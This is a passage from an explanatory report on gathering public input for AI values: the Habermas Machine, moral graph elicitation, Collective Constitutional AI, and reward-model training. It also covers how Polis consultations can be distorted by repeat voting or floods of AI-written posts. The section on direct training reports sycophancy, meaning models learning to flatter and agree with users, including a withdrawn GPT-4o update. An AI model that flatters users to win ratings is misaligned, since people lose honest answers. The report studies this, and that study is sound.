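In two other projects, people judge something closer to an argument. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, helps small groups write a joint statement on a political question. Each member first writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts several statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

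Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges also rated them higher for quality and clarity. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, gives the system as an example of analysing what people write as well as how they vote. Members can give reasons in their opinions and criticisms, which can then reach the final text. But the system is designed to find a statement that the members will endorse, so a vague compromise could do better than a sound argument that one of them rejects.

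The Meaning Alignment Institute developed moral graph elicitation and tested it on 500 Americans with funding from OpenAI. A chatbot asks how an AI should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and helps the participant state the value behind their answer. Other participants read a story about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. Their votes form arrows between values, and the system favours the values that the arrows point to.

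About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. It is better to ask people whether a move from one value to another is "wiser" than to ask "Do you agree?", because they then compare two ways of thinking about the same case. But someone who already holds the second value will probably see the move as progress, so the belief effect can return. The story about the move may also make it sound wise whatever the values are.

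| Project | What people rate | How the project combines the ratings | Distortions it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Agreement with short rules | Multiplies agreement across opinion groups | Belief effect, wording, early votes, number of groups |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Outcomes (ready-made answers), with written reasons | A model compares them with the Spec and staff decide | Belief effect, choice of prompts, the model's reading of the Spec |
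| CoVal | Criteria for a good answer | Averages, weighted by number of raters | Dominant views, influence of the criteria that people see first |
| Habermas Machine | Draft statements for a group | A voting rule applied to predicted rankings | Preference for vague compromises, errors the whole group shares |
| Moral graph elicitation | Whether one value is wiser than another | Arrows between values | Belief effect, how the story presents the change |

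### When ratings train the model directly

Most chatbots learn from people's ratings without anyone first turning those ratings into written rules. People choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour answers that match their own views, the reward model learns to reward agreement.

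The usual formula for this has the same form as the model of debate.org votes:

chance that raters prefer A to B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that AI notices on benefit letters are a waste of money and asks what it thinks. One answer agrees with her, and the other gives the argument about appeals. If people in her position choose the first answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher than the other's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

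Training can turn this small preference into a strong habit. A common method maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Its ideal solution multiplies the original odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). Even odds become 1.5 to 1 when β is 1, and about 58 to 1 when β is 0.1. More ratings would measure the 60% more precisely but would not reduce it.

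When the rater's opinion is visible in the conversation, as in this example, the model can learn to agree with each user, which researchers call sycophancy. Otherwise, it can only learn the views most common among the raters.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in a large set of comparisons. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Like upvotes, these ratings don't specify which quality of an answer the user is judging.

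CoVal shows how raters' shared views can affect the score. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. One of the four main criteria is that the model affirms that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Two versions of GPT-5 met it. Many people would agree with that criterion, but a model trained on it would learn the participants' moral view, whatever the parent believed. Hitzig and colleagues themselves warn that a higher score is not always better, and suggest removing a disputed criterion to see whether the ranking of models changes.

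Anyone can read the principles in a written constitution, which makes such influences easier to find but doesn't remove them. Participants' opinions affected which principles Anthropic's public model got, and both models in that experiment were also trained on ordinary human ratings of helpfulness.

### Counting what people want and testing what they claim

How much the belief effect matters here depends on what the votes are for. One side of the dispute appeals to legitimacy, arguing that when companies choose values for systems that a large part of the world uses, the people affected should have a say. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to identify principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory. On this view, a vote for a rule expresses what the voter wants, so the belief effect is what the vote is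 meant to measure, and correcting for it would be like discounting the votes of people who already supported a candidate.

Even on this view, the counting has to be fair, and that depends on the software. Grossi argues that algorithms are essential to the legitimacy of deliberation platforms, but finds that researchers have hardly studied which algorithms the platforms should use. The reordering of rules X and Y above is a small example of why the choice matters.

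On the other hand, many choices about AI depend on what is true, and adding up votes doesn't test a factual claim or a chain of reasoning. For instance, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, a risk participants could hardly judge because they saw one conversation at a time. OpenAI also notes that participants might rate an erotic story as harmless without having considered children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

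Some questions about AI are questions of value, such as whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Someone who votes for liberty because she cares about it more has not made a mistake that an expert could correct. The votes in Anthropic's project are evidence on this question, and they show that neither answer had broad enough support to bind everyone. Arguments can still help, since she might vote differently after thinking about a user who wants to evade quarantine during an epidemic. But no test could show that her final answer was wrong, so in the end it makes sense to count votes.

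It is a factual question whether more wrongly refused applicants win appeals when the government tells people that software scored their benefit applications. The Polis vote at the start of this report, in which 93% supported such notices, can't answer it. Even if those supporters also said that notices work, their answers might reflect little more than support for the idea. Officials could find out by sending notices to a random half of applicants and comparing how many wrong decisions people get overturned in each half. If there was no difference because people had stopped reading the letters, the official with the unpopular objection would have been right.

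The counting view works well for the question of value and badly for the factual one, but most policy questions combine the two, and a single vote doesn't show people's reasons. Some people may want the notices only because they expect more successful appeals, while others think people have a right to know in any case. A consultation could ask, "Would you still want notices if they led to no more successful appeals?" Suppose 93% want notices, but only 60% would still want them in that case. Officials would use the 93% figure if the trial showed that notices led to more successful appeals and the 60% figure if it didn't, so the public would still decide what matters.

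*Chain of Alignment* (2024) divides the work in a similar way. The public agrees on objectives for how a model should behave, and experts write detailed rules to achieve them. The researchers tried these rules on prompts about mental health. This approach suits cases where people share a goal and experts know how to reach it. It is harder to apply to catastrophic risk from AI, where experts disagree. There, whoever decides which questions count as technical can also take a decision away from the public.

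Discussion is another way to test reasons before counting. In *vTaiwan*'s process, the Polis vote came before face-to-face meetings, so it helped set the agenda but did not decide the law by itself. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that uses people's votes to form discussion groups. People who voted alike talk first, so that less common interests get a proper hearing, and then join mixed groups. *Beyond Polarization* found a link between well-justified support and changes of opinion, which gives some reason to expect such discussions to reward good arguments, though a discussion takes far more of each person's time than a vote.

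Huang and colleagues accept that their participants might have given more considered views if they could have deliberated. They would also show people examples of how a model behaves under a rule. Seeing the request for a ghost story refused, for instance, might have changed some votes on "least scary".

### Organised votes and AI-written submissions

Both sides' arguments depend on the votes coming from real people who each vote once. Polis prioritises easy access over identifying participants and usually recognises them by a browser cookie, so someone who clears the cookie can vote again as a new participant. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over concerns about vote integrity, but careful cheating would be hard to spot in these records.

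Group-aware consensus makes it easier to block a rule than to promote one. Suppose 70 people in each of two groups have voted on a rule, and 63 in each agree, giving it a score of 0.79. Seven more disagreements in one group would push it below Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. If only 50 people in that group had agreed, the rule would need 41 more agreements from the group to reach the cut-off. Attackers adding these votes would also have to vote like that group's members on other statements, or Polis might place them in another group. Anthropic's project recruited participants through a survey company, which makes this kind of attack harder than in a consultation open to anyone with the link.

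Written submissions have a different weakness: large consultations already receive too many posts and too much repetition, as Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*. People share their own ideas without noticing other people's, and officials struggle to evaluate the results. Language models make it easy to add thousands more posts, worded differently enough to pass a simple check for duplicates.

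Such a flood would benefit from Polis's boost for new statements. Polis gives a statement with no votes about seven times the priority of an equally extreme one that 45 of 50 voters have agreed with and two have passed on. Real participants would spend much of their time voting on the flood, and good statements from other people would get fewer votes.

Merging duplicates, as Huang and colleagues did, stops repeated ideas from taking extra places in the final list, but only after voters have spent time on them. Organisers can instead approve each statement before anyone sees it, as they did in about half of the conversations for which Gelauff could establish the moderation policy. This gives them more power over what the public can vote on. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) considers using language models to help with moderation, which would reduce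 the work of handling a flood of statements. However, Behrendt and colleagues note that AI moderators could remove too much. Polis does not notify participants when it rejects their statements.
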